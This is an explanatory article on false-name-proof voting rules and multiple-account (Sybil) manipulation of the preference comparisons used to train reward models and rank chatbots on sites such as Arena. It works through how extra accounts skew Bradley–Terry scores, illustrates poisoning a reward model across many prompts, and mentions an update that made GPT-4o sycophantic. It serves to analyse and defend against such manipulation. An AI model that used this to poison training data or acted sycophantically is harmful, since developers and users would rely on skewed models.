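# False-name-proof mechanisms and multiple-identity attacks on preference data collection

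## Accounts, people and comparison data

A rule for making collective decisions is false-name-proof if nobody can do better by taking part under several identities than under one. The idea belongs to mechanism design, the branch of game theory concerned with choosing rules that give good outcomes even when participants act in their own interest. Researchers first defined it for internet auctions and later applied it to online votes. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, rank finished models on the same kind of judgement, and collect both through accounts. Platforms record accounts rather than the people behind them, here called raters, and a rater may have more than one account. A rater who gains by using several is engaged in false-name manipulation.

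### From one choice to a trained model

In a comparison, one or two language models write two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response, and usually an account identifier and a time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production version at Meta, built for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and alternative replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they find them. The team filters the pairs by differences in length and emoji count, so that the model trained on them does not learn to reward length for its own sake.

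The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each option a score s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

which is the same as saying that the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals s_A − s_B. Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. Fitting the model means finding the gap that makes these choices most probable. That happens when the predicted probability equals the observed share, 0.6. The odds are then 60/40 = 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5 = 0.405. (On the Elo scale familiar from chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, this is about 70 points.) Now let one person who likes B open 20 extra accounts and choose B with each. The count is 60 to 60 and the gap is zero. Ten more accounts make it 60 to 70, and B leads by 0.154. The formula has no term for who made a choice.

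A ranking of models can stop at this step, but training needs more because a language model keeps producing responses that nobody has scored. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score r. For every comparison in the dataset, training lowers −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the network's output in place of a fixed score. Nie and colleagues start from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and use the resulting scores to guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers want the reward model to generalise from honest comparisons,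 but it also generalises from dishonest ones, so either kind can change the scores of responses that no rater read.

The fit also relies on assumptions about where the comparisons come from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two relevant ones: comparisons are sampled without bias, and a chain of match-ups connects every pair of models. A rater with 30 accounts violates the first assumption, but no individual record shows it.

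### Where the accounts are

On a paid labelling platform, the raters are workers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as expert annotators following written guidelines. The operator decides which items each worker sees, so it can give one item to several workers and check whether they agree. It can also time them, and because it pays them, it has a payment destination for each account. A developer that buys its labels from a vendor may see much less of this information and depends on the vendor to know that worker 17 and worker 52 are different people.

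Inside a product, the raters are ordinary users, who usually tap a thumb or a heart under a single response rather than compare several. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions in Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, so the team built a dataset of a million examples in which such reactions made up 10%, roughly a hundred times their natural share. Each reaction therefore counts for far more in training than in the original traffic, whoever made it. The team calls such feedback sparse, binary and "occasionally adversarial". Nie and colleagues also found user signals noisy and gave priority to annotators' comparisons. But button data do reach deployed models, and can skew them even without false names. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within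 days because the model had become sycophantic. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

A product operator can observe a lot about an account. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address and phone number among the identifiers it collects at sign-up, and OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* describes inferring a device's general location from its IP address, partly to detect unusual logins. The operator also has the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire exchange for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. This is good for privacy, but it means that whoever prepares the training data cannot tell from the identifiers whether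 fifty ratings came from fifty users. Any per-account limit therefore has to be applied before the link is removed.

Public voting sites have the least information about their raters. The best-known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the site's public log from May 2023 to August 2024. It holds about 1.8 million blind votes under 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes per identifier. On the models whose versions stayed fixed, the busiest 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. Each identifier is a scrambled form (a hash) of the network address from which the vote came. A student residence behind one address can therefore appear as a single very active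 voter, while somebody who votes at home, at work and on a phone can appear as three people.

The operator has more data than the public log contains. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers account details, email address, device and browser type, screen resolution and time spent on each page. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) listed automated bot detection, a test for voters with suspicious voting patterns, and a cap on daily votes per network address as controls. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like, though only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking. The site may also share votes with the models' developers to help them improve their models, so a vote cast to lift a model on the leaderboard can also become training data.

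### Ten accounts and ten people

Ten records that all prefer response A may come from ten unrelated people or from one person using ten accounts. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the same scores in both cases, but the amount of evidence is very different. In the 60-to-40 example, if the 100 raters are independent, the gap of 0.405 has a standard error of about 0.20, so we can say with some confidence that A is ahead. If the 100 accounts belong to ten people who each repeat one opinion ten times, there are only six judgements against four. The gap is still 0.405, but the standard error is about 0.65, which is too large to conclude much, and an analyst who counts accounts instead of people will wrongly report it as 0.20.

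Similar behaviour across accounts does not prove that they share a controller, because real people's votes can also shift together. For the same pairs of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose within individual identifiers and for 17 of the 18 fixed models with the most votes. The researchers attribute this to voters raising their standards as better models came out. A filter that penalised accounts for shifting together would have caught a large share of real voters. Such filters can also wrongly penalise minorities who share an unusual preference, and these raters' comparisons are the hardest to replace.

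Ten real people who agree beforehand to vote for A are not engaged in false-name manipulation either, because each casts only one vote. One may still object to the campaign, but it does not break a rule that limits every person to one vote. Accounts bought from strangers are an awkward intermediate case, because ten people may have registered the accounts while one person decides how they all vote.

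### Influence and pay

People open extra accounts for two reasons, and a defence against one can be useless against the other. Some want to influence the scores, such as a company that wants its model higher on a leaderboard or a campaigner who wants a chatbot to answer differently. They will work for nothing and may even pay.

A worker who wants extra pay does not care where the scores end up. With a second account, the worker can get paid twice for one judgement by labelling an item and then entering the same label again under another name. This harms the data because the copied label looks like independent confirmation, which is what the platform was paying for when it gave the item to two workers. A second account can also collect another sign-up bonus or get round a limit on tasks per worker. Apart from these gains, splitting work between accounts does not raise pay at a flat rate, since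 100 comparisons earn the same through one account as through two.

A cap on how far any account can move a score therefore obstructs the campaigner but does not affect the copying worker. A charge of five dollars per account stops a worker whose second account would earn four dollars, but it will not deter a company with a product launch at stake.

### The Sybil attack

One defense is to make sure that each account belongs to a different person. Computer scientists met the same problem in networks of machines, and in 2002 Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* argued that it has no practical solution without a central authority. In a network without one, a machine might store copies of a file on three others in case one of them is bad, but this gives no protection if the three are one machine using three names. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, and the term now covers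 any attempt to subvert a system through many identities under one controller.

Without an authority to verify identities, two machines can prove they are distinct only by doing something one machine could not, such as each solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur shows that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests happen one after another, any attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same resources. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers fails once the attacker holds as many identities as are required to vouch, because these can admit unlimited others. If the machines that vouch test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain 20 identities when there are 1,000 honest machines and 50 must vouch for each newcomer. Preventing these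 attacks would require participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to test everyone at the same moment, and more identities to vouch for each newcomer than there are bad machines. Douceur considered these conditions neither justifiable nor achievable at scale.

The argument carries over fairly directly to people with accounts. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for humans and hard for programs, is a resource test that applicants take one after another. It stops a script from registering thousands of accounts, but it does not stop a person from registering several by hand, as Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. Identifying voters by a hashed network address has a precedent in Douceur's paper, which discusses a storage system that named its machines partly this way. He considered this an implicit reliance on an authority,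 the body that allocates addresses, and warned that unrelated changes to addressing could undermine it. That body never promised one address per person. Conitzer and Yokoo add that any limit per address has to be rather high because many users can share one.

Unlike a leaderless network, a labelling company can ask for a passport, which makes the passport office the authority. Douceur's result rules out confidence in distinct identities only when nobody vouches for them. An operator who will not or cannot ask for documents has to expect some false names, and a few may be enough to change the result of a vote. Conitzer and Yokoo accept this and look for rules under which extra identities don't benefit their owner.

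### Majority rule and the second account

Three properties need separating. A rule is strategy-proof if no participant ever gains by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. It satisfies participation if no one ever gains by staying away. It is false-name-proof if no one ever gains by using extra identities. (Formal definitions of false-name-proofness usually include strategy-proofness as well.)

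In a majority vote between options A and B, suppose a coin toss settles ties and m is the number of other votes for A minus the number for B. A voter who prefers A makes the final margin m + 1 by voting honestly, m by abstaining and m − 1 by voting for B. A's chance of winning is 0 when the margin is negative, one half when it is zero and 1 when it is positive, so it never falls as the margin rises. For every value of m, voting honestly is therefore at least as good for this voter as voting for B, which makes majority rule strategy-proof, and at least as good as abstaining, which means that it satisfies participation.

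With k accounts, the same voter makes the margin m + k, so the reason for voting honestly is now also a reason to open more accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo give a small example with one voter for A and two for B. If each votes once, B wins by two to one. A second account for A's supporter forces a coin toss, and a third wins the election by three to two. The voter can overcome any lead for B by adding enough accounts. Majority rule is not false-name-proof because another vote for A can only help A, which is also what made voting worthwhile. Ignoring the votes and tossing a coin would remove the incentive to add accounts, but it would also remove the reason to vote, and the theorems on free accounts leave little middle ground between a coin toss and majority rule.

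The Bradley–Terry fit for two responses has the same defect, since the sign of the score gap depends only on which response has the majority. In the earlier example, 21 extra accounts would give B the higher score. A fitted score is in one respect more vulnerable than an election, where a false vote has no effect unless it changes the winner. A single extra choice for B, making the count 60 to 41, shrinks the gap from 0.405 to 0.381, and the reward model trains on that choice like any other.

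## Voting rules when extra accounts are free

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified exactly which rules avoid the weakness of majority rule when extra accounts are free. He considered rules that take any number of rankings of a fixed set of options and choose a winner, possibly using chance. He required each rule to be neutral, meaning that renaming the options only renames the winner; to satisfy participation; and to be false-name-proof in a strong sense, meaning that no voter gains by casting additional votes, whether or not they match the first.

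Under every rule that meets these requirements, the operator ignores the votes with some fixed probability k and picks an option at random. Otherwise, the operator draws two options at random. If one is ranked above the other in every vote, it wins. If not, the operator flips a fair coin to choose between them. These rules differ only in the value of k, and the votes have the most influence when k is zero.

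They have little influence even then. Suppose 100 voters all rank A first, B second and C third. A wins if either of the two pairs containing it comes up, but B wins the third pair, so A loses a third of the time even though everyone ranks it first. With m options, A's chance of winning is 2/m, which is 20% when there are ten. If one of the 100 voters instead ranks B ahead of A, both still beat C, but a coin toss decides the draw of A and B. Each then wins half the time overall, so one voter has cancelled the lead that the other 99 gave A.

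### The proof for two options

The proof is short when there are only two options. It uses conditions from *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008), with the cost of an extra vote set to zero. Here p(x, y) is the probability that option A wins when A has x votes and option B has y.

1. By participation, a supporter of A must not lose by voting, so p(x + 1, y) ≥ p(x, y) for every x and y.
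2. By false-name-proofness, a supporter who has already voted once must not gain from a second vote, so p(x + 2, y) ≤ p(x + 1, y).
3. Step 1 also applies to the second vote and gives p(x + 2, y) ≥ p(x + 1, y). Together with step 2 this makes the two sides equal. Once A has one vote, further votes for A change nothing.
4. The same argument for B's supporters shows that once B has one vote, further votes for B change nothing.
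5. So whenever both options have at least one vote, p(x, y) = p(1, 1).
6. With one vote each, swapping the names of the options leaves the same two votes. Neutrality then requires equal chances, so p(1, 1) = 1/2.

If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, we can remove A's votes one at a time without changing A's chances, until one vote is left on each side. A and B then each have a 50% chance of winning, so A's chance was also 50% with 100 votes, and would be the same with a million.

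Only the unanimous case remains. If all the votes are for A, A wins with a fixed probability q, and participation requires q to be at least 1/2, A's chance when nobody votes. In Conitzer's terms, q is 1 − k/2. The best choice is q = 1, which Conitzer and Yokoo call the unanimity rule. They check case by case that a supporter of A gains nothing from extra accounts under this rule. If nobody else votes for B, one honest vote is enough for A to win. If the others are split, this voter can't change A's chance of winning. If the others all vote for B, one vote for A leads to a coin toss, and a second vote doesn't change that.

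The unanimity rule gets worse as the electorate grows, because large groups almost never agree completely. If each voter independently prefers A with probability 0.9, then 50 voters are unanimous about 0.5% of the time, and the rule picks the winner by coin flip in all other cases. Wagman and Conitzer describe the rule as completely unresponsive in the limit.

The argument uses neutrality only at step 6. Without neutrality, p(1, 1) can be any probability, including 0 or 1, so the operator can replace the coin flip with a default. Suppose B wins unless every vote is for A. A supporter of B needs only one account to keep B, and a supporter of A gains nothing from a second account, because no number of votes for A can remove somebody else's vote for B. However, one person can block everyone else. Many of the rules that work when accounts are free have this form, with a default that is replaced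 only when nobody objects.

### Choosing a random voter's favourite

When voters can't use false names, choosing partly by chance is a more attractive compromise. The operator can draw one vote at random and choose that voter's favourite. Voters have no reason to lie under this rule, because a vote matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter's stated favourite wins. An option that 30% of voters put first has a 30% chance of winning, so minorities keep some influence. Conitzer and Yokoo note that Gibbard's 1977 characterisation of strategy-proof randomised rules permits this method, and also permits drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them.

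Voters can manipulate both methods with false names. The second method fails because it uses majority rule, which extra accounts can sway. For the first, the random draw, suppose that 99 other people vote and none of them shares your favourite. With one account, your chance of getting it is 1 in 100. With 11 accounts it is 11 in 110, or 10%, and with 99 accounts it is one half. Every extra account raises your chance, so the draw is fair only if each ballot belongs to a different person.

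### Rules without chance

Economists have separately studied deterministic rules, which a developer may prefer to settling anything by coin toss. Bu (2013), in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness*, connected false-name-proofness to properties that economists already knew, including anonymity and population monotonicity. Anonymity means that the result depends on the votes and not on who cast them. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, explain population monotonicity as the requirement that new voters never make anyone already present better off, and they call it strong. This requirement is relevant because an extra account looks like a new voter, and its owner is already present. Bu proved that a rule with both properties is false-name-proof if it is also strategy-proof. If voters are never indifferent between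 options, every false-name-proof rule also has all three properties.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic strategy-proof rule under which three or more options can win is a dictatorship, provided that voters may rank the options in any order. A dictatorship is not anonymous, because its outcome depends on who the dictator is. It follows from Bu's result that no deterministic false-name-proof rule can choose among three or more options. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) conclude that only constant rules, under which the votes never matter, are false-name-proof. That is slightly too strong, since an operator could ignore all but two options and apply the default rule to them, choosing A unless every voter prefers B to A.

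Bonifacio and Fioravanti's results concern a simpler manipulation, in which a voter keeps refreshing a web page and selecting the same option. They call a rule false-name-proof if such copies never help the voter. (They use "strong false-name-proofness" for Conitzer's version, which also covers extra votes that differ from the first.) If voters are never indifferent between different options, even this weaker property, combined with participation, implies that the winner depends only on which distinct votes are present. To see why, let X be the winner without a copied vote and Y the winner with it. False-name-proofness requires the voter to like X at least as much as Y. Participation must also hold for the copy, since the operator cannot tell it from a real voter with the same preferences, so someone with those preferences must like Y at least as much as X. Without indifference, X and Y must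 be the same.

If adding or removing a copy of a voter never changes the winner, the rule must be anonymous. One voter can be replaced by another with the same preferences by adding the newcomer and then removing the original, and neither step changes the winner. An anonymous rule cannot also be neutral unless it uses randomness. If one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, swapping the two options should swap the winner under a neutral rule. But the swap produces the same two votes with their owners exchanged, so an anonymous rule must keep the same winner. Three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB create the same conflict for three options.

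If the operator gives up neutrality, a voting rule can ignore duplicate ballots, but a voter can still gain under some of these rules by submitting different ballots from extra accounts. Suppose the options are listed in the fixed order X, Y, Z, and the winner is the highest option on the list that anyone ranks first. One voter prefers Z, then X, then Y, while everyone else ranks Y first. Y wins, and repeating the vote for Z changes nothing. But if that voter uses a second account to rank X first, X wins, which the voter prefers to Y.

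### Choosing a set of features

Some votes choose a combination of options instead of a single one. For example, an operator might ask users which optional features a chatbot should have, such as memory, jokes and web search, and then switch on any combination of them. A voter's preferences over combinations are separable if adding a feature the voter likes on its own always makes a combination better for that voter, and adding any other feature always makes it worse.

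Fioravanti and Massó found all the deterministic rules for this setting that are strategy-proof, resist copied votes and allow any combination of features to win. Under these rules, the operator must decide in advance whether each feature will be included if at least one voter wants it or only if every voter does. Repeating a vote has no effect, because one request is enough to include a feature under the first test and one refusal is enough to exclude it under the second. The result also holds under the stronger definition, in which the extra votes may differ.

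This avoids the coin toss because the rule can treat all features alike while making either "in" or "out" the default. However, neither test considers how many users are on each side. Under the first, one user who wants jokes outweighs 100 who do not, and under the second, one user who dislikes them outweighs 100 fans. An operator might accept a veto for a feature that could harm people, or a single request for one that others can ignore, but neither test is a sensible way to measure what most users want.

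The escape also depends on separable preferences. As an example of a non-separable preference, Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a hiring committee member who would gladly employ either of two professors but expects chaos if both join the department. If voters may hold any preferences over combinations, no rule that uses only each voter's favourite combination can resist copied votes, satisfy participation, treat the objects alike and let every combination win. If the operator allows even one non-separable preference, at least one of the rules that worked before gives some voter a reason not to vote.

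### Choosing a point on a line

Voting looks more promising when the group must choose a number, such as the right length for an answer, and each voter wants the result as close as possible to their ideal. The median of the reported ideals is strategy-proof, since a voter whose ideal is below the median changes nothing by reporting a lower number and can only push the median further away by reporting a number above it. The median also minimises the total distance between the voters' ideals and the result.

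The median is not false-name-proof. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) gives an example in which three voters have ideal points 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 2. If the first voter opens two more accounts and reports 1 with each, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median moves to 1. The median resists an extreme report from one account, but enough accounts with ordinary reports can move it.

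Todo and colleagues then found every deterministic rule that does work. They started from a 1980 theorem by Moulin. It covers rules that are strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient, where efficient means that no other point would be better for some voter and worse for none. With n voters, each of these rules takes the median of the n reports together with n − 1 fixed points that the operator chooses in advance. False names leave only the rules whose fixed points all coincide at a single point α, which must stay the same however many accounts take part:

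f(x₁, …, xₙ) = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α, …, α), with n − 1 copies of α.

The result is α whenever α lies between the lowest and the highest report, and otherwise it is the report closest to α. With α = 5 and the reports 1, 2 and 3, the result is 3, and adding two accounts that report 1 does not change it. If the person who reported 3 reports 8 instead, the result is 5.

A target rule treats α as the default and moves away from it only when every voter wants to move in the same direction, and then only as far as the voter who wants to move least. Extra accounts are useless under such a rule. If the other voters' reports lie on both sides of α, the result is α whatever you do. If they all lie above α, you can bring about only results between α and the lowest of them, and an honest report from one account already gives you the closest of these to your ideal. The same reasoning applies in reverse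 if they all lie below α. Todo's *Mechanism Design with Uncertainty* describes the class of acceptable rules as shrinking drastically once false names are possible, and notes that the remaining rules are known as target rules.

This can leave the majority much worse off. If one voter is at 0, 100 voters are at 1, and α is 0, the result is 0 and the distances add up to 100. The median is 1, with a total distance of 1. Choosing the result partly at random helps somewhat, but Todo and colleagues show that it cannot solve the problem. In a vote between two people, at 0 and at 1, their distances from any result add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must expect a distance of at least one half. If that is the person at 1, then under a false-name-proof rule, 100 voters at 1 facing one voter at 0 must also expect at least one half each, or 50 in total. Otherwise, the person at 1 in the two-person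 vote could do better by opening 99 extra accounts. If it is the person at 0, the same argument applies with the 100 voters at 0 and the single voter at 1. The loss relative to the median therefore grows with the number of voters under any such rule.

False-name-proof rules do better when the operator cares mainly about the worst-off voter. One such rule chooses the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. If the reports span a length L, the voter farthest from the result is at distance L when the rule picks an end and L/2 when it picks the midpoint, which averages 3L/4. That is 1.5 times the L/2 that always choosing the midpoint would achieve with honest reports, and no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a better ratio, with or without false names. When accounts are free, extremes are easier to respect than majorities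 because a voter needs only one account to report an extreme.

### From votes to comparison data

None of these papers deals with reward models, so applying their results to training data needs a separate argument. The argument is simple for a single pair of responses on which raters disagree. Suppose an operator shows many accounts the same prompt with the same two responses and then labels one response as the better. If raters care which response gets the label, this is an election with two options. It is also natural to require neutrality, since a fair test should not favour a response for being on the left or for coming from a particular company. Conitzer's theorem then applies directly. When 60 accounts choose A and 40 choose B, the only neutral way to choose the label that gives nobody a reason to open more accounts is to toss a coin.

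Few developers would accept a coin toss, and often they would be right. If most raters have one account and no thought of opening another, the coin toss discards much honest information to remove a temptation that few of them feel. The theorem concerns incentives, and how many people act on them is an empirical question. When one of the responses comes from the model already in use, that response can be the default instead, but then a single objection would block any improvement.

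The two-option proof also applies to a reward model's continuous scores if each rater simply wants one response to score as high as possible. The proof uses p(x, y) only as a number that A's supporters want to raise and B's supporters want to lower, so steps 1 to 5 still hold when the score gap between A and B replaces it. At step 6, neutrality makes the gap zero. A false-name-proof fit would therefore give a gap of zero both for 60 votes against 40, where the Bradley–Terry model gives 0.405, and for 99 votes against 1.

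Other raters may think that A is only slightly better, and for them the problem resembles choosing a point on a line. They would want only a limited number of extra accounts. In the 60-to-40 example, a rater who believes that the right gap is 0.2 would stop after about nine extra votes for B, since 60 to 49 gives a gap of 0.203. Those nine false votes would still benefit the rater. A target rule would remove that benefit, but it requires knowing the size of the gap that each rater wants, which comparisons do not record. Even with that information, the score would leave its default only if every account wanted to move it in the same direction.

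Generalisation across prompts changes the problem more deeply, and mostly for the worse. On a site where visitors write their own prompts, nearly every pair of responses receives only one vote. A single vote is always unanimous, so an operator who applied the unanimity rule to each pair would accept almost everything. The disagreement appears only in training, when the network has to fit thousands of comparisons with one set of parameters. For example, an attacker who wants shorter answers to medical questions can submit a hundred different medical prompts and choose the shorter answer each time. Removing duplicate votes does not help either, because each vote is on a different prompt.

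The result on sets of features does not solve this problem. It requires that the operator can choose any combination of features, but a network that learns to prefer short medical answers may also start to prefer short legal ones. It also requires separable preferences, but a rater may like one behaviour only in combination with another, such as confident answers only in a model that checks its facts.

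Generalisation makes manipulation harder to aim, since a rater cannot know exactly how a comparison will affect scores elsewhere. Strict false-name-proofness must hold whatever the other participants do, so this uncertainty matters less for it than for a weaker version that Wagman and Conitzer mention, which requires only that using one account be best on average given what the voter expects. But a rater who expects an honest comparison to move the model in a good direction will usually expect the same of a second, similar comparison from another account. A large dataset can make each comparison's expected effect very small. Even a tiny gain is a reason to open another account while accounts are free, but a small charge or a little effort per account could outweigh it.

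## Voting rules when extra accounts cost something or can be checked

Wagman and Conitzer worked out how much a small charge can achieve in a vote between two options, A and B. Each voter's first vote is free, since most people already have an account. Every further vote costs c, the identity cost, which is the money or effort needed to get one more usable account. A voter gets a value of 1 if the preferred option wins and 0 otherwise, so a vote that raises that option's chance of winning by 0.1 is worth 0.1. Opening another account is worthwhile only if the gain is greater than c.

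Let x_A and x_B be the numbers of votes. If both options have votes and A is level or ahead, the best rule sets

P(A wins) = min{1, 1/2 + c(x_A − x_B)},

and B's chance follows the same formula when B is ahead. If only one option has votes, it wins.

### What one more vote may gain

The formula comes from a limit on how much one vote can change the result. In a tie, neutrality gives each option a chance of 1/2. One more vote for A might come from a supporter who has already voted, so it must not raise A's chance by more than c, or that supporter would profit from a second account. The same limit applies to each further vote, so a lead of t votes can raise A's chance to at most 1/2 + tc, or to 1 if that is smaller. The rule gives the leader this maximum at every count, so no other neutral rule that is false-name-proof and satisfies participation comes closer to majority rule. Opening t extra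 accounts costs a voter tc and gains them at most tc.

With c = 0.15, A's chances of winning are as follows.

| Votes for B | 0 for A | 1 for A | 2 for A | 3 for A | 4 for A | 5 for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
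| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the row with two votes for B, the first vote for A raises A's chance of winning from 0 to 0.35, which is more than c. This does no harm, because the first vote for A must be somebody's free one. Each later vote adds 0.15, up to 0.95 at five votes to two. At six votes the formula gives 1.10, so A wins for certain.

When c is zero, the formula reduces to the unanimity rule. When c is at least 1/2, a lead of one vote is enough to win, as in ordinary majority rule.

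### Large electorates

The rule randomizes only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), which is five votes if c is 0.1. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of voters, but leads tend to grow as more people vote. So, as Wagman and Conitzer prove, the probability of choosing the majority's option tends to 1 as the number of voters increases. This holds even in the hardest case, where each voter is equally likely to prefer either option. In that case, with c = 0.1, the rule picks the minority's option about 9% of the time with 101 voters and 3% with 1,001.

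Conitzer and Yokoo argue that majority rule would give voters a reason to open extra accounts, even if its results nearly always match those of the other rule. The operator could then no longer take the votes at face value. The other rule removes that incentive but occasionally produces a bad result. For example, with c = 0.01, an option that is 25 votes behind still wins a quarter of the time.

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. Voters may have different costs, as long as c is no higher than the lowest of them. If the first vote also costs something, participation fails because some people will not bother to vote, but those who do still have no reason to vote twice. The number of options is harder to change. With three options, Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule only for voters who care only whether their favourite wins, and only when every option has at least one vote. Under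 that rule, a vote for one option can improve another's chance of winning. If c is 0.3 and A, B and C have four, two and one votes, B cannot win, but a second vote for C raises B's chance to about 3%. For four or more options, they give a way to compute a rule but no general formula.

Bulk discounts on accounts make the problem harder. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, allow the total cost C(n) of holding n accounts to follow almost any pattern. If each further account costs at least as much as the last, the formula still holds, with c as the cost of the first extra account. If each costs less than the last, their rule sets A's chance to 1/2 + C(x_A) − C(x_B), provided that x_A votes against a single vote would not already make A certain to win. Suppose C(n) is 0.02 times the square root of n − 1. The first extra account then costs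 0.02. If every extra account cost that much, a lead of 25 votes would make A certain to win. With the discount, a lead of 600 to 500 gives A only a 54% chance. Wagman (2009), in *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions*, shows that the rule still approaches majority rule in large electorates if the lead needed for certainty grows slowly enough, roughly more slowly than the square root of the number of votes.

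### Coalitions that share the cost

The basic rule assumes that whoever opens an account pays for it alone. In the table above, two votes each for A and B give A a 0.5 chance of winning. If A's two supporters agree to add one vote each, the chance rises to 0.8, so each gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15. They could also add a single vote and split its cost, in which case each gains 0.15 at a cost of 0.075.

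To prevent this, one more vote must gain less when more people could share its cost. If A already has k supporters, the vote may add at most c/k to A's chance. The best rule under this tighter limit sets

P(A wins) = min{1, 1/2 + c(1/x_B + 1/(x_B + 1) + … + 1/(x_A − 1))}

when A is ahead and both options have votes. At five votes to two with c = 0.15, the sum in brackets is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.083, and A's chance is 0.66 instead of 0.95.

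Having more voters does not make this rule follow the majority more reliably, because for large numbers the sum is close to the logarithm of x_A/x_B. The result therefore depends on the ratio of the votes, not the size of the lead. With c = 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins about 57% of the time, whether the count is 2,000 to 1,000 or 2 million to 1 million. It is certain to win only when it has about 148 times as many. Wagman and Conitzer prove that with c = 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of voters supporting A, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in the limit. With c = 0.01 the figure is 49%, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

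This result guards against conspiracies that all of A's supporters may join and in which every member keeps a promise to pay. Thousands of strangers would struggle to organise one, because each would prefer the others to buy the accounts. A company's employees or a well-organised fan group could do it more easily. An operator who worries only about small coalitions could set a less strict limit, but might underestimate how well people organise.

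### Account costs and the value of winning

The harder problem is that c is the cost of an account as a fraction of the voter's stake, because the model sets the value of winning at 1. If an account costs $1 and the result is worth $10 to a voter, c is 0.1 and a lead of five votes is decisive. If the result is worth $1 million, c is one millionth, and the rule randomises until the lead reaches 500,000 votes. The lead required is the stake divided by twice the price of an account. c must be no higher than any participant's true cost relative to their stake, so the participant with the most to gain determines the lead required for everyone.

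Companies often have such stakes. Wagman cites film producers and cruise lines, which can raise their own ratings by submitting many reviews, and an AI developer whose model is on a leaderboard is in a similar position. Suppose each of the 491,867 voter identifiers in Arena's public log cast one vote between two models and 60% chose A. If c is one millionth, A's lead of about 98,000 would give it just under a 60% chance of winning. The operator could raise that slightly, to 60%, by letting one randomly drawn voter decide the result.

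The theorem about large electorates still holds for this value of c, but the electorates must be enormous. If 52% of voters prefer A, an expected lead of 500,000 requires 12.5 million voters. If voters are evenly divided, the typical lead is about the square root of their number, so a lead of 500,000 would require about 250 billion voters.

Guessing the stake too low can make buying accounts profitable. Suppose an operator assumes that nobody values the result at more than $10,000 and that accounts cost $1. The rule then uses c = 0.0001, and a lead of 5,000 votes is decisive. A company with $1 million at stake whose model is 5,000 votes behind can buy 10,000 accounts for $10,000 and go from certain to lose to certain to win. Each $1 account raises the company's chance of winning by 0.0001, which is worth $100, so it gains by buying more until its win is certain.

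An operator can make accounts more expensive, for example by asking for identity documents, but modest increases have little effect. For a lead of 500 votes to be decisive with $1 million at stake, an account would have to cost $1,000. Conitzer and Yokoo also mention detecting manipulators and punishing them severely in the real world, but consider this extremely difficult.

Alternatively, an operator can publish a score that changes gradually instead of naming a winner. With 60,000 choices for A and 40,000 for B, one more choice for B narrows the Bradley–Terry gap by 0.000025. A company that values each unit of the gap at $10,000 gains 25 cents from that choice, so it will not pay $1 for the account. Further accounts move the gap even less. With 60 choices against 40, however, one more choice for B is worth about $247 to the same company. Large counts can therefore protect a score that people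 value in proportion to its size, but they protect a ranking much less, because being first may be worth a great deal and the top two models may be nearly tied.

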